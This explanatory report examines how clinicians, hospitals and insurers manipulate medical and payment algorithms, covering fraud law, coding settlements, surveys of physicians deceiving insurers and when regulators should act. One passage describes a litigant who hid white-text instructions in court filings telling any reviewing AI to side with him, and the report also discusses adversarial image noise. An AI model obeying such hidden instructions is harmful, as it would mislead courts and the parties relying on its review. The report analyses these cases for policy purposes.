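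The revised claim may not withhold anything important. By the usual definition, a patient has metabolic syndrome if she has at least three of five signs: a large waist, high blood pressure, high triglycerides, low levels of "good" cholesterol and high blood sugar. The claim omits the label but keeps most of the facts behind it, so an insurer's doctor who saw obesity, high blood pressure and high triglycerides listed there could infer the syndrome. The omission gets around a justified refusal if the insurer had a good reason to refuse treatment for the syndrome, but it corrects a mistake if the refusal was an accident of how the insurer's software pairs codes.

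A general duty to include every relevant fact would also be too broad. Every record leaves out almost everything about a patient, and a physician usually can't know which facts an insurer's model would have used. A dermatologist who takes five photographs and submits one has withheld four, but she might have done the same for a colleague, because people tend to send the sharpest picture.

### What the False Claims Act punishes

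The False Claims Act, the main federal law against overbilling, requires a falsehood for liability. It applies when someone knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to, and the falsehood is material. A person acts "knowingly" if they know the truth, deliberately avoid learning it or recklessly disregard it. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. A falsehood is material if it naturally tends to influence payment or could do so. The Act protects federal programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid, so deceiving a private insurer generally comes under other fraud laws.

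Liability for causing a false claim matters when software generates the bill. The Department of Justice's *United States Files False Claims Act Complaint Against Vohra Wound Physicians* alleges that the company hired physicians without wound care expertise and gave them training that deliberately confused surgical with non-surgical procedures. If so, the people who designed the software might have known that a bill was false when the physician at the bedside did not.

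A violator of the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss, or twice the loss if a court reduces it in some circumstances, plus a penalty for each violation. eCFR's *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015*, the government's online text of the regulation, gives the penalty as $14,308 to $28,619 as of July 2026. For small claims, the penalties far exceed the damages. If a clinic knowingly overbilled Medicare by $50 on each of 1,000 visits, triple damages would be $150,000 and the penalties at least $14.3 million. Settlements are usually less severe. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that the Justice Department has long refrained from seeking the penalties when it settles.

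Someone who games an algorithm usually has little defence on materiality, since she chose the code or phrase because it would influence payment. She also knows whether what she wrote is true, so the case against her tends to depend on whether it is false. If each code is accurate, the Act doesn't punish her for submitting it, even though she chose it to influence payment.

Half-truths are an exception. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim can be false if it describes the services provided but is misleading because of what it leaves out. A separate federal regulation on false claims, which CustomsMobile's *Basis for civil penalties and assessments* reproduces, covers an omission only if the missing fact is material, its absence makes the statement false, and the person had a duty to include it. The omitted metabolic syndrome code is material,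 because insurers were refusing claims that contained it. But a claim that lists the component diseases is hard to call misleading, and whether the physician had a duty to add the syndrome would depend on the coding rules and her contract with the insurer.

A diagnosis can also be true of the patient and still make a claim false. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs health plans and medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million over diagnosis codes for their Medicare Advantage members. According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the rule at issue requires the record of a face-to-face visit to support each diagnosis. It also lets a plan report a diagnosis from an outpatient visit only if the condition required or affected the patient's care, treatment or management at that visit.

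The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then urged physicians to add them to the records of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. Kaiser allegedly set goals for individual physicians and linked bonuses to those goals. The government cited warnings from Kaiser's own physicians and audits by its compliance office as evidence that Kaiser knew the practice was unlawful. Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente to pay $556M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud claims* reports that the alleged scheme added about half a million diagnoses and brought in around $1 billion in extra payments, so the settlement was a little over half of the alleged gain. No court ruled on liability, and the Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026)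 quotes Kaiser's statement that the agreement contains no admission of wrongdoing.

This rule affects software that searches charts for secondary diagnoses. Suppose a program finds a low blood count that no doctor noticed during an outpatient visit. The anaemia may be real, but it did not affect the patient's care, so the code for it would be invalid under the Medicare Advantage rule. In a hospital stay, a repeat blood test could make the same code valid, and software could easily suggest the test along with the code. The hospital would then satisfy the rule with a cheap test that the patient may not have needed.

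A search can also mislead by looking in only one direction. Gibson Dunn describes a March 2026 settlement in which a national insurer paid $117.7 million. The insurer had allegedly reviewed charts for extra diagnoses to submit, but declined to withdraw earlier codes that the same reviews showed to be unsupported. Even if every added code was correct, the insurer would still have been keeping money for codes it knew to be wrong. A hospital may be outside the Act if its software finds only diagnoses that pay and it has no false codes to withdraw, even though its records give a lopsided picture of its patients.

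### Motive, benefit and concealment

True codes can still distort a payment, so accuracy alone doesn't rule out manipulation. Asking whether the clinician would have done the same without an algorithm is also an unreliable test, because it catches acceptable conduct along with manipulation. It rightly catches imperceptible noise added to an image, since nobody would add that for a human reader. But it also catches a physician who starts noting physiotherapy in her charts after learning that a plan pays for a scan only after six weeks of it, even though the plan wants her to note it. A signed override would be caught too, because without an algorithm there would be nothing to override.

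A better test is whether the change would matter to a competent human reviewer. A note recording six weeks of failed physiotherapy should persuade a person as well as a model, so it is evidence. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" should persuade only a badly trained model. This test also has problems, because some models legitimately use patterns that people miss, and human reviewers can also be swayed by particular words. In Medical Economics' *Can lying be good medicine*, a physician recalls that after 45 minutes a clerk said "headache" would get a CT scan approved, so they settled on that diagnosis.

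Asking who benefits seems to separate advocates from profiteers, and the law sometimes takes this into account. Practice Fusion, which sold medical records software that showed physicians alerts during visits, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes how the company solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and had input into its design. Practice Fusion admitted the kickbacks, although the wider civil claims remained allegations. Here the software was manipulating the clinicians. Prosecutors brought the criminal charges under anti-kickback law, so they didn't need to prove that the alert contained a false statement.

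Without a kickback, the fact that someone benefits is weaker evidence of manipulation. A physician who wins approval for a patient's operation is often paid for performing it. A hospital that adds a missing diagnosis gains money, but the diagnosis may be accurate. A physician who gains nothing may still be wrong about what her patient needs.

It is easier to establish whether the clinician told the people who rely on the output what she had done than why she did it. In August 2026, a Connecticut court considered this kind of concealment in legal filings. Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, had added instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing his filings to agree with him. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court noticed the extra white space. Elliott said he was auditing the court's AI systems.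 He argued that the instruction would reveal such a system if the court had one and do nothing if it didn't.

Judge Walter Spader Jr. didn't believe him. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision at length. Spader wrote that a filing's integrity rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Elliott could have addressed any AI in visible words, which the other side could have answered, and Spader took the hiding as evidence of malicious purpose. He compared the text to a private communication with the judge. The court did not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect on any ruling, but Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". (When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, it noticed the hidden text, ignored it and ruled against Elliott.)

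Elliott hid more messages after the court had warned him, so Spader made him file on paper from then on but let the lawsuit continue. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, call it apparently the first American decision to sanction someone for such an attack on a court. They also describe a Brazilian tribunal that had fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their claim for hiding instructions. Connecticut's new rules on AI dealt with unreliable output, such as invented citations, so Spader relied on the older duties of good faith and candour. Medicine could also rely on existing duties, since a physician must keep honest records whether a person or an AI reads them.

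Imperceptible noise is the closest medical equivalent of Elliott's white text, because a person and a machine get different messages from the same file. With the opioid phrase, a reviewer can see every word, so on a narrow reading it satisfies Spader's premise, but the physician conceals why she chose those words. Lawyers also choose words for effect, but in court the other side can respond, whereas an insurer's model may approve the request without anyone at the insurer reading it.

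Requiring clinicians to disclose the reason for every choice of words would be unworkable. A more reasonable test is whether the clinician would be willing to explain the choice to the person who relies on the output. It would be awkward to tell an insurer "I wrote lumbago because your model scores it lower", but not "I took the photograph from this side because the light was better". The test depends on the clinician answering honestly, and a request can be wrong even when the clinician is open about it.

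### How many physicians deceive insurers for patients

Physicians who misrepresent a patient's record to help the patient often feel that they had no good alternative. In 1998, Wynia and colleagues mailed a survey to a random national sample of 1,124 practising physicians, and 720 (64%) answered. Of those, 39% reported using at least one of three tactics (exaggeration, changed diagnosis codes and invented symptoms) "sometimes" or more often in the past year to get coverage for needed care.

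Because some physicians did not answer, the share of the whole sample who used the tactics could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the nonrespondents used them, to 61%, if all of them did. The true figure is presumably well inside that range.

Physicians who used the tactics differed from the others in several ways. The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for other factors. The odds of something are the share of people who do it divided by the share who don't. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

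| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that "gaming the system" is necessary for high-quality care | 3.67 | 2.54–5.29 |
| Has had patients ask for deception of insurers | 2.44 | 1.72–3.45 |
| Feels pressed for time during visits | 1.69 | 1.21–2.37 |
| More than 25% of patients on Medicaid | 1.60 | 1.08–2.38 |

Respondents who thought gaming necessary were probably about twice as likely as the others to use the tactics, even though the odds ratio was 3.67. California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS* reports that 29% of respondents held this belief. If about 61% of them and about 30% of everyone else used the tactics, the odds ratio would be close to 3.67 and the overall share would be 39%. Some believers may have adopted the belief to justify what they were already doing.

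Physicians who worried more about prosecution for fraud were not detectably more or less likely to use these tactics (P = 0.34). The threat of prosecution may not have deterred anyone, or it may have had an effect that the comparison could not show, because physicians who use the tactics have more reason to worry about prosecution. Among those who used the tactics, 54% said they did so more often than five years earlier.

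*Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, a later analysis of the same survey, found that the hassle of insurers' reviews contributed indirectly to manipulation. It concluded that manipulation reflects both personal values and pressure from patients, purchasers and workload. AAFP, the family physicians' academy, quoted Wynia and colleagues' suggestion that these physicians may see manipulation as covert advocacy "and even a professional obligation".

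In a later Medical Economics survey, 32% of internists admitted to fudging diagnoses and 10% of paediatricians said they had misled insurers. These figures are lower than in the *JAMA* survey, but they don't show a decline, because the *JAMA* survey counted any of three tactics. The *JAMA* data are 28 years old and predate insurers' use of machine learning to review requests. They also record what physicians believed their patients needed, and nobody checked the charts, so they can't show how often the physicians were right, which is the quantity q needed to set a policy on overrides.

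### Whether deceiving a payer can be right

*Why Physicians Ought to Lie for Their Patients* (Tavaglione and Hurst, 2012) defends some of these physicians. Tavaglione and Hurst list three standard objections: gaming may hurt the patient it is meant to help, it may hurt other patients, and it violates contracts and the fair distribution of resources. They reply that these objections judge conduct in an imperfect world by the standards of an ideal one, which they call the "idealistic fallacy". The objections assume a fair insurer, but an insurer that wrongly refuses necessary care is not fair. They also argue that medicine has its own internal morality, which commits a physician to her patient's good and can make gaming a duty under specific circumstances. Advisory Board's summary of the debate, *Should doctors lie to insurers on behalf of patients* (2013), quotes them describing truth-telling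 in such a case as "honoring an ideal principle in a non-ideal world".

The argument succeeds against the claim that deceiving an insurer is always wrong. If a patient will die without a drug, the insurer has refused it by mistake, and no appeal can be heard in time, it is hard to see why the insurer's right to an accurate form should matter more than her life. But physicians can also be mistaken about what their patients need, and some profit from the treatment. A rule that permits physicians to lie whenever they are certain also permits them to lie when they are certain but wrong, and the lie withholds the information that would have let the insurer catch the mistake.

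The objection about harm to the patient is stronger now that software reads the record. A false diagnosis entered to change one algorithm's output can also affect others. "Chronic alcohol dependence" might lower the patient's score in an insurer's hypothetical model and raise it in a hospital's real one. In an emergency, a doctor may withhold a sedative because of the entry, which the patient may not know exists.

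Other ethicists argued that if too many physicians "play Robin Hood", patients will find it harder to get necessary care. This seems right, at least where insurers respond, because an insurer that expects exaggeration will discount what every physician writes or demand more proof. The patients of honest physicians then lose out, since their records look no different from exaggerated ones. Wynia and colleagues warned that tighter restrictions lead in turn to more manipulation. A physician considering one lie can reasonably reply that her single case won't change the insurer's rules, but 39% of physicians could make the same argument.

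Thomas Huddle of the University of Alabama argued that lying erodes the moral fabric of medicine even when the cause is good. Robert Sade of the Medical University of South Carolina argued that each lie makes the next one easier, until physicians become "morally disengaged" and capable of harm. The survey is little help in judging Sade's claim, because the 54% who reported using the tactics more often may have been forming a habit or facing stricter insurers.

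The public did not seem to lose trust in physicians either. In American Medical News (2005), Wynia recalled that people were "unperturbed" by his findings and that many were glad to have someone on their side. This was his impression, not a poll, and those people were presumably thinking as patients rather than as premium payers. Insurers' trust in medical records is most at risk, and patients with accurate records depend on that trust.

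Professional codes support both sides to some extent. The American Medical Association's principles require physicians to be honest in all professional interactions, with no exception for insurers, and to strive to report colleagues who engage in fraud or deception. They also require a physician caring for a patient to regard responsibility to that patient as paramount. The two duties conflict only if the physician has no honest way to get the care approved. Insurers nearly always offer one, such as an appeal, but a physician with a full waiting room can hardly spare 45 minutes on the telephone, and a patient who needs treatment this week can't wait a month for a decision.

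### Six cases

The table applies the six questions to the cases above, along with a signed override. "Provider" includes the physician who made the entry.

| Case | False statement? | Relevant fact withheld? | Same without the algorithm? | Disclosed? | Who gains? | Honest route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible noise in an image | Yes, about where the image came from | Yes, the alteration | No | No | Provider | Submit the original and appeal |
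| Chosen camera angle | No | Perhaps, the other pictures | Possibly | Image yes, reason no | Provider, and the patient if the mole is dangerous | Submit all the pictures |
| Omitted metabolic syndrome code | No | A label, but few facts | No | No | Patient and provider | List the code and appeal |
| Opioid phrase | "Lumbago" no; "dependence" yes, if the diagnosis is abuse | Only the reason for the wording | No | Words yes, reason no | Patient, if the physician is right | Depends on the plan |
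| AI-found diagnosis, true but untreated | Not about the patient, perhaps about the visit | Not by itself | Doubtful | Code yes, search usually no | Hospital | Report it only if the coding rules allow |
| Signed override with reasons | No, if the reasons are true | No | No | Yes | Patient, if the physician is right | This is one |

Asking what would have happened without the algorithm is the least useful of the six tests, because anyone applying it would have to condemn the signed override along with the doctored image. The tests of falsity and benefit give different answers about the opioid phrase and the AI-found diagnosis. The physician may have written something false to help a patient, while the hospital is making money, possibly from an accurate and permitted code. A prosecutor would probably find the physician's entry easier to attack, but most patients would sympathize more with her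 than with the hospital.

Disclosure is the only test that separates the signed override from all the other cases. A clinician can satisfy it by writing one more sentence, and a reviewer can apply it without guessing her motives. It is therefore the best basis for deciding what to call manipulation, but a poor basis for punishment, because it groups the omitted syndrome code with the doctored image. Falsity is a better threshold for punishment, and the severity of the penalty should depend on benefit and on whether the clinician had an honest route.

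The physician in the opioid scenario could replace her workaround with an open override by leaving "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse" in the record and explaining why the score is wrong for this patient. That helps only if someone at the insurer reads the explanation and can act on it. If nobody does, her patient may not get the drug if she is honest, and Tavaglione and Hurst's defence of the covert phrase is strongest in that case. Even then, she would do better to change only "back pain" and leave "chronic alcohol abuse", because other doctors may act on a false diagnosis of alcohol dependence for years.

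## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Once an insurer or regulator has decided what counts as manipulation, it still has to choose when to write a rule against it. Finlayson and colleagues asked whether to act in the "early, uncertain days" of medical AI or wait until the algorithms and the procedures around them had settled. They borrowed this framing from the history of the internet, whose designers deliberately left many problems for later.

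### The procrastination principle

The idea began as advice about where to put a safeguard. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A bad disk, a software error, a lost packet or a crash can damage the file on the way. Even an extremely reliable network would prevent only transmission errors, so the program would still have to compute a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) for the finished copy and compare it with the original's. Because the program needs this check anyway, a near-perfect network saves some repeated attempts but does not make the copy any more correct. They concluded that a network should usually leave such functions to the programs at its ends, which have the information about what their users need.

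Programmers at MIT assumed that their files were safe because their network checked every packet on each hop between machines. But the network didn't check data while a machine held it in memory, and one machine was swapping a pair of bytes there about once in every million bytes. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by hand from old listings.

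The 1984 paper discusses where to put a function but not when to add it. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who later co-wrote the 2019 paper, pointed out that if a network leaves a function to its ends, people can add it after the network is running. In *Battle of the Networks*, a chapter of his book *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, Zittrain (2008) used the name "procrastination principle" for the assumption that most of a network's problems can be solved later or by others. He paired it with the assumption that users would not disrupt the network on purpose.

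The trust was reasonable while the users were mostly the engineers who had built the network. Then in November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. Within a day it got into an estimated 5 to 10% of the roughly 60,000 connected computers, according to Zittrain's *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma* (2008). The main practical results were a new emergency response centre and advice to install software fixes. Nobody seems to have considered redesigning the network, since keeping out hostile programs would also have kept out most of the useful ones.

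Zittrain finds it striking that so few truly disruptive incidents followed over the next two decades. That is some evidence for waiting, because security rules written for 60,000 university machines might have prevented much of what people later built. But in *Stopping the Future of the Internet* (2008), he writes that the principle "has its limits", and that once a problem has appeared, changes to the network itself should be among the options.

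### Rules that come too early or too late

Finlayson and colleagues thought early action could, at best, give health care more resilient systems before anyone attacked them. At worst, it could lock health care into an inaccurate threat model (an idea of who will attack, and how) and clumsy regulation that leaves less room to respond to unforeseen threats.

This could easily have happened with their own work. The 2018 experiments used images because most of the prominent research on both attacks and medical AI was about images. After criticism, the group turned to insurance claims, where most of the industry's machine learning was already in use. A regulator who had read only the first paper might have ordered insurers to defend against altered pixels, even though Finlayson could find no insurer at the time that used an image model to approve claims. The order would not have protected against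 manipulated billing codes or, later, prompt injection.

The case against waiting is known as Collingridge's dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who set it out in 1980. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," a line reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time people can see a technology's harms, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes much of the expense to the groups that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue. Those groups were already large in medical billing in 2019. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* put hospitals' spending on billing at up to $99,000 per physician per year. A rule that changed how hospitals may search for billing codes would now also meet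 opposition from the companies that sell the search software.

In drug trials, regulators had a chance to act while change was still easy. By 2019, they had expressed interest in letting algorithms measure whether a treatment worked. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that a company could then add adversarial noise to the images taken after treatment to get the result it wanted. If a regulator requires proof of untampered images before the first such trial, the burden is modest because companies can plan for it. If it waits until several drugs have been approved using algorithmic measurements, the same requirement would cast doubt on medicines that patients are already taking.

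The dilemma is milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulators cope fairly well when a technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way. For example, they eventually cleaned up car pollution, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the roads. AI-assisted coding mostly fits this description, because a false code raises a payment in the same way whether a person or a program chose it, and auditors already know how to read a chart. However, the article considers risks harder to control when they depend heavily on people's responses, and manipulation is a response to an algorithm or a rule. Some of what a regulator learns by watching for a year will therefore be out of date once its rule changes people's incentives.

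Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think later writers have neglected Collingridge's own remedies. These include keeping several options open and choosing technologies that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake. For a regulator worried about choosing the wrong target, this suggests starting with rules that are easy to withdraw, such as a reporting duty that expires after two years.

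### Harm that nobody can undo

Acting late works only if the damage done in the meantime can be repaired. An insurer that has overpaid for anaemia codes can often reclaim the money, but nobody can reverse the birth defects that follow when a pregnant woman takes thalidomide on a manipulated model's advice. The precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, holds that uncertainty is not a good reason to delay preventing harm that may be serious or irreversible. Under this principle, a regulator shouldn't wait for a count of injured patients before protecting a model that prescribes drugs.

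Precautions can also do irreversible harm. A strict block on opioid prescriptions can put a patient into sudden withdrawal. Holding back every vulnerable algorithm until it is robust would deny patients the benefit of the good ones for an unknown and possibly very long time. Finlayson and colleagues saw no prospect of adequate resilience soon, because a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs only one that works.

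So irreversibility is a reason to prefer arrangements in which someone can still correct a mistake, such as letting a model recommend drugs while a physician prescribes them, and not always a reason to prefer the stricter rule. Zittrain draws a similar lesson from the internet and Wikipedia, where experiments went best when people could contain failures "as learning experiences rather than catastrophes".

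### Whether the internet is a good guide

In the file-transfer example, the people at both ends want an exact copy. In prior authorization, the ends are the physician's office and the insurer, and they may disagree about what result is correct. A checksum can show that the record arrived unchanged, but not whether the patient needs OxyContin.

Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline and warned that the ends must be identified carefully. For example, a recorded message needs more protection against lost sound than a live telephone call, where the listener can ask the speaker to repeat what was missed. If the relevant end in medicine is the physician, the argument supports leaving the judgment with her, because she has examined the patient and the insurer's model has not. If the relevant end is the insurer, the argument supports checking claims at the point of payment, much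 as banks use audits to catch both mistaken withdrawals and faults in their own systems.

Either way, the patient has no part in the checking, although she suffers most if it fails. She usually can't inspect the model and may not know what her record contains. Home computer owners were in a similar position. Network engineers expected them to protect their own machines, but most couldn't. Zittrain notes that internet providers could sometimes spot an infected computer easily but had little incentive to act, because disconnecting a customer led to complaints and long support calls. An insurer that can pass overpayments on through higher premiums may also have little incentive to look for manipulation.

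The assumption of trust fits medical payment even worse. Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* describes a follow-up paper from 2000 in which Clark recognised that many internet users no longer had one another's interests at heart. Medical payment had no earlier period of trust, since providers were shaping claims before insurers had any machine learning.

In one respect, though, waiting is safer in medicine than it was on the internet. An insurer controls its own model and can presumably change it within weeks of finding a problem. AT&T had the same kind of control over its phone network. In the 1970s, hackers made free long-distance calls using a toy whistle from a cereal box, which produced the tone that controlled the lines, and AT&T could remove the weakness because it ran the whole network. Hospital records are more like the internet because they sit in hundreds of separate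 systems. A safeguard that depends on those systems needs an early start, while a change to one insurer's model can wait longer.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations trade off. Suppose a well-targeted intervention imposes a burden of 10 units, counting both the paperwork and the honest requests it blocks. A badly targeted one imposes a burden of 25, because the regulator also has to undo and replace it. The chance of targeting the intervention badly is 40% now and would be 10% after a year of study.

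The expected loss from acting now is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 25 = 16. The expected loss from acting in a year is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5, plus whatever harm manipulation does during the year. Waiting is better only if that harm is below 4.5. In general, the harm must be below (p₀ − p₁)(W − G), where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of aiming wrongly now and later, W is the loss from a wrongly aimed intervention and G is the loss from a well-aimed one. Waiting is worth most when a regulator will learn a lot and a wrongly aimed intervention is much worse than a well-aimed one.

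| Case | Chance of aiming wrongly after a year | Harm during the year | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing model | 10% | 3 | 14.5 | 16 |
| Prescribing model | 10% | 12 | 23.5 | 16 |
| Billing model, but nobody studies the problem | 40% | 3 | 19 | 16 |
| Billing model, but any intervention costs 4 more in a year | 10% | 3 | 18.5 | 16 |

The billing model's harm is low because the insurer might lose 6 and recover half. Injuries from the prescribing model can't be undone, so the regulator should act at once, even though it may well choose the wrong target. The last two rows show that waiting can be a mistake for a billing model too. The regulator learns nothing from a year in which nobody reads any charts, and if hospitals and vendors entrench themselves meanwhile, the extra cost can outweigh the value of what the regulator has learned.

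The calculation slightly favors early action because it assumes that even a wrongly aimed intervention stops the year's harm. If such an intervention stopped none of the harm, the expected loss from acting now would be 16 plus 40% of the harm, and waiting would be better up to a harm of 7.5. The choices in the first two rows would not change. A prescribing model that will probably injure nobody may still need immediate action because of rare disasters. A 2% chance of a harm of 500, for example, is an expected harm of 10, which is above either limit.

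A regulator can sometimes get the benefit of waiting without most of the harm. Suppose it limited the prescribing model to advising physicians for the year, and this reduced the harm from 12 to 2 but added a loss of 1 from slower service. The total loss from waiting would then be 14.5, less than the loss from acting now.

### Triggers to write down in advance

Regulators won't know the year's harm in advance, so they need observable signs that waiting has become too harmful. They should choose these signs before anyone has a result to defend. Some experts saw the Morris worm as a serious warning and others saw it as a fun puzzle, and nothing in Zittrain's account suggests that anyone had agreed beforehand how large an incident would justify structural changes. Hospitals and insurers already disagree in the same way about what the growth in coding means.

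Each trigger should also name the response, or reaching it will only start another debate. The table gives one possible set.

| Trigger | What to specify | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive gap | Whether the person who supplies the data gains from a particular output | Random chart audits from the first day |
| Automatic action | The date from which outputs take effect without a person's decision | A review before that date |
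| Reversibility | Whether someone can correct a wrong output before it does harm | If not, safeguards before launch |
| Severity | A confirmed case of serious injury from manipulated input | An immediate return to advice only |
| Measured prevalence | A rate of manipulation found by random audit | A rule against the kind of manipulation found |

The incentive gap comes from Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, which asks whether whoever runs the algorithm and whoever sends it data have different interests. He thought the answer might be no in many settings. In payment systems it is nearly always yes, so if the gap directly triggered a new rule, that rule would apply to every insurer from the start. The gap is more useful as a reason to begin measuring.

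The move to automatic action is the easiest trigger to observe when the algorithm's owner sets a date for it, but it can also happen gradually. If physicians accept 99% of a model's recommendations within a few seconds, the model is close to making the decisions, even if it is officially only advisory. A high acceptance rate might only mean that the model is good, so it should prompt a review of the decisions before anyone restricts the model.

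To judge reversibility, the regulator can compare how long an error takes to correct with how long it takes to cause harm. Medicare's 72-hour limit for a standard coverage decision is probably short enough for a patient with a week's supply of medication left, but too long for one who has run out.

Prevalence works well as a trigger for billing but badly for rare injuries. The random audit in the earlier example, which estimated a rate of 2% with a range of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%, would clearly reach a 1% trigger. It would reach a 2% trigger only if the rule used the estimate rather than the lower end of the range, so the regulator should say in advance which one applies. If one prescription in 10,000 were manipulated, a sample of 1,000 would contain no cases about nine times in ten. For a prescribing model, one confirmed serious injury should therefore be enough to trigger intervention. The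 auditor should be someone whose business the resulting rule would not affect, because a hospital or vendor would have a reason to find a rate just under the limit.

### What has changed since 2019

Several conditions that made waiting reasonable in 2019 no longer hold in late 2026. Growth in insurers' use of AI for prior authorization was only a prediction in the 2019 paper, but that use is now common. Attacks also take less skill. The attack on the mole classifier required special software, whereas a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence, like the ones Elliott hid in his court filings. Hospitals' coding software has also spread, and its makers now defend it, so the entrenchment Collingridge warned about is well under way.

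Other conditions have changed less. Defences still have drawbacks, including refusals of harmless questions. There is still no good evidence that anyone has used imperceptible image noise against a working medical system for gain. Most importantly, nobody has published a rate of manipulation based on a random sample of charts.

In seven years of waiting, regulators have learned to look mainly at text and billing codes, but not how much manipulation they would find there. They would learn little more from another year without audits. For billing models, it makes sense to start random audits now and hold back new rules until the results reach a threshold set in advance. A model that prescribes or refuses treatment without a person's decision should have safeguards in place before it is used.

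## Making manipulation harder and less profitable

When a random audit finds more manipulation than its threshold allows, the payer has to respond. It can change the payment formula so that a false entry earns less, check where each entry came from, or punish people who enter false ones. Some payers have taken the cruder step of reducing what they pay for whole classes of claims. All of these measures also burden providers and patients who did nothing wrong.

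### What a payment formula invites

Strategic classification is the theory of prediction rules whose subjects change their data in response. Its basic result can be shown with one variable. Suppose Medicare pays an insurer t for each unit of illness in a member's record. The insurer can exaggerate the illness by an amount a, but it has to pay people to search charts for extra diagnoses. The easy ones run out first, so the cost rises faster than the exaggeration. Researchers often write this cost as ½ha², where a larger h means that the record is harder to manipulate.

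The insurer's profit from exaggerating is ta − ½ha². Each further unit brings in t and costs ha, so the insurer stops where the two are equal, at a = t/h. Medicare pays t for each of those units, so it overpays by t²/h.

With t = 2 and h = 4, the insurer exaggerates by 0.5 and Medicare overpays by 1. Half of that is wasted, because the insurer spends 0.5 on exaggerating. Halving t to 1 would cut the overpayment to 0.25, but it would also halve what Medicare pays for real illness. An insurer with very sick members would then lose money on them and have a reason to look for healthier ones. Doubling h to 8 would cut the overpayment only to 0.5, but it would not change the payment for real illness.

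In this model every insurer exaggerates by the same amount, however ill its members are, so Medicare could subtract 1 from each payment. In practice h differs between insurers. Suppose half of them have an h of 4 and the other half never exaggerate. The average overpayment is then 0.5. If Medicare subtracts 0.5 from every payment, the exaggerators are still overpaid by 0.5 and the honest insurers are underpaid by 0.5.

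Medicare does something very similar. Under risk adjustment, its payment for each Medicare Advantage member depends on her risk score. By law, Medicare cuts all these scores by at least 5.9% to offset heavier coding. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), part of a yearly report to Congress by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, estimates that 16% of members were in plans whose coding in 2024 added less than the cut removed. Eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare's level, so the cut recovered only a fraction of what they gained.

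### Dropping the diagnoses that are easiest to exaggerate

*Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ease with which insurers can exaggerate a diagnosis is generally not enough reason to stop paying for it. The paper considers a regulator who can only choose which diagnoses count towards payment and shrink the payment rates for the diagnoses she includes, using ridge regression. This method fits the payment formula to past data in the usual way but adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared payment rates, so a larger λ pulls all the rates towards zero.

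Dropping a diagnosis removes the exaggeration it encouraged, but also loses any predictive information the remaining diagnoses don't carry. It also affects how well a single λ suits the diagnoses that remain. If insurers can exaggerate them all about equally easily, one λ suits them all, and the regulator can keep them and shrink their rates, even if they are very easy to exaggerate. If one diagnosis is much easier to exaggerate than the others, any λ will be too weak for that diagnosis or too harsh for the rest. Dropping it then makes sense, particularly if a diagnosis that is harder to exaggerate carries nearly the same information.

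One of the paper's examples has two diagnoses. The first predicts costs, but the regulator is unsure how easily insurers can exaggerate it. The second is at least as hard to exaggerate and nearly always accompanies the first (correlation 0.98). The table shows the worst-case error that manipulation and the regulator's own precautions add to payments.

| Policy | Added error, worst case |
|---|---|
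| Keep the original rates and subtract the expected exaggeration | 1.00 |
| Drop the first diagnosis, without shrinking | 0.27 |
| Keep both and shrink | 0.24 |
| Drop the first diagnosis and shrink | 0.17 |

Dropping the suspicious diagnosis does worse than keeping it if the regulator doesn't shrink the substitute, because insurers will exaggerate the substitute instead. Subtracting a fixed amount does worst because it depends on correctly guessing the amount of exaggeration.

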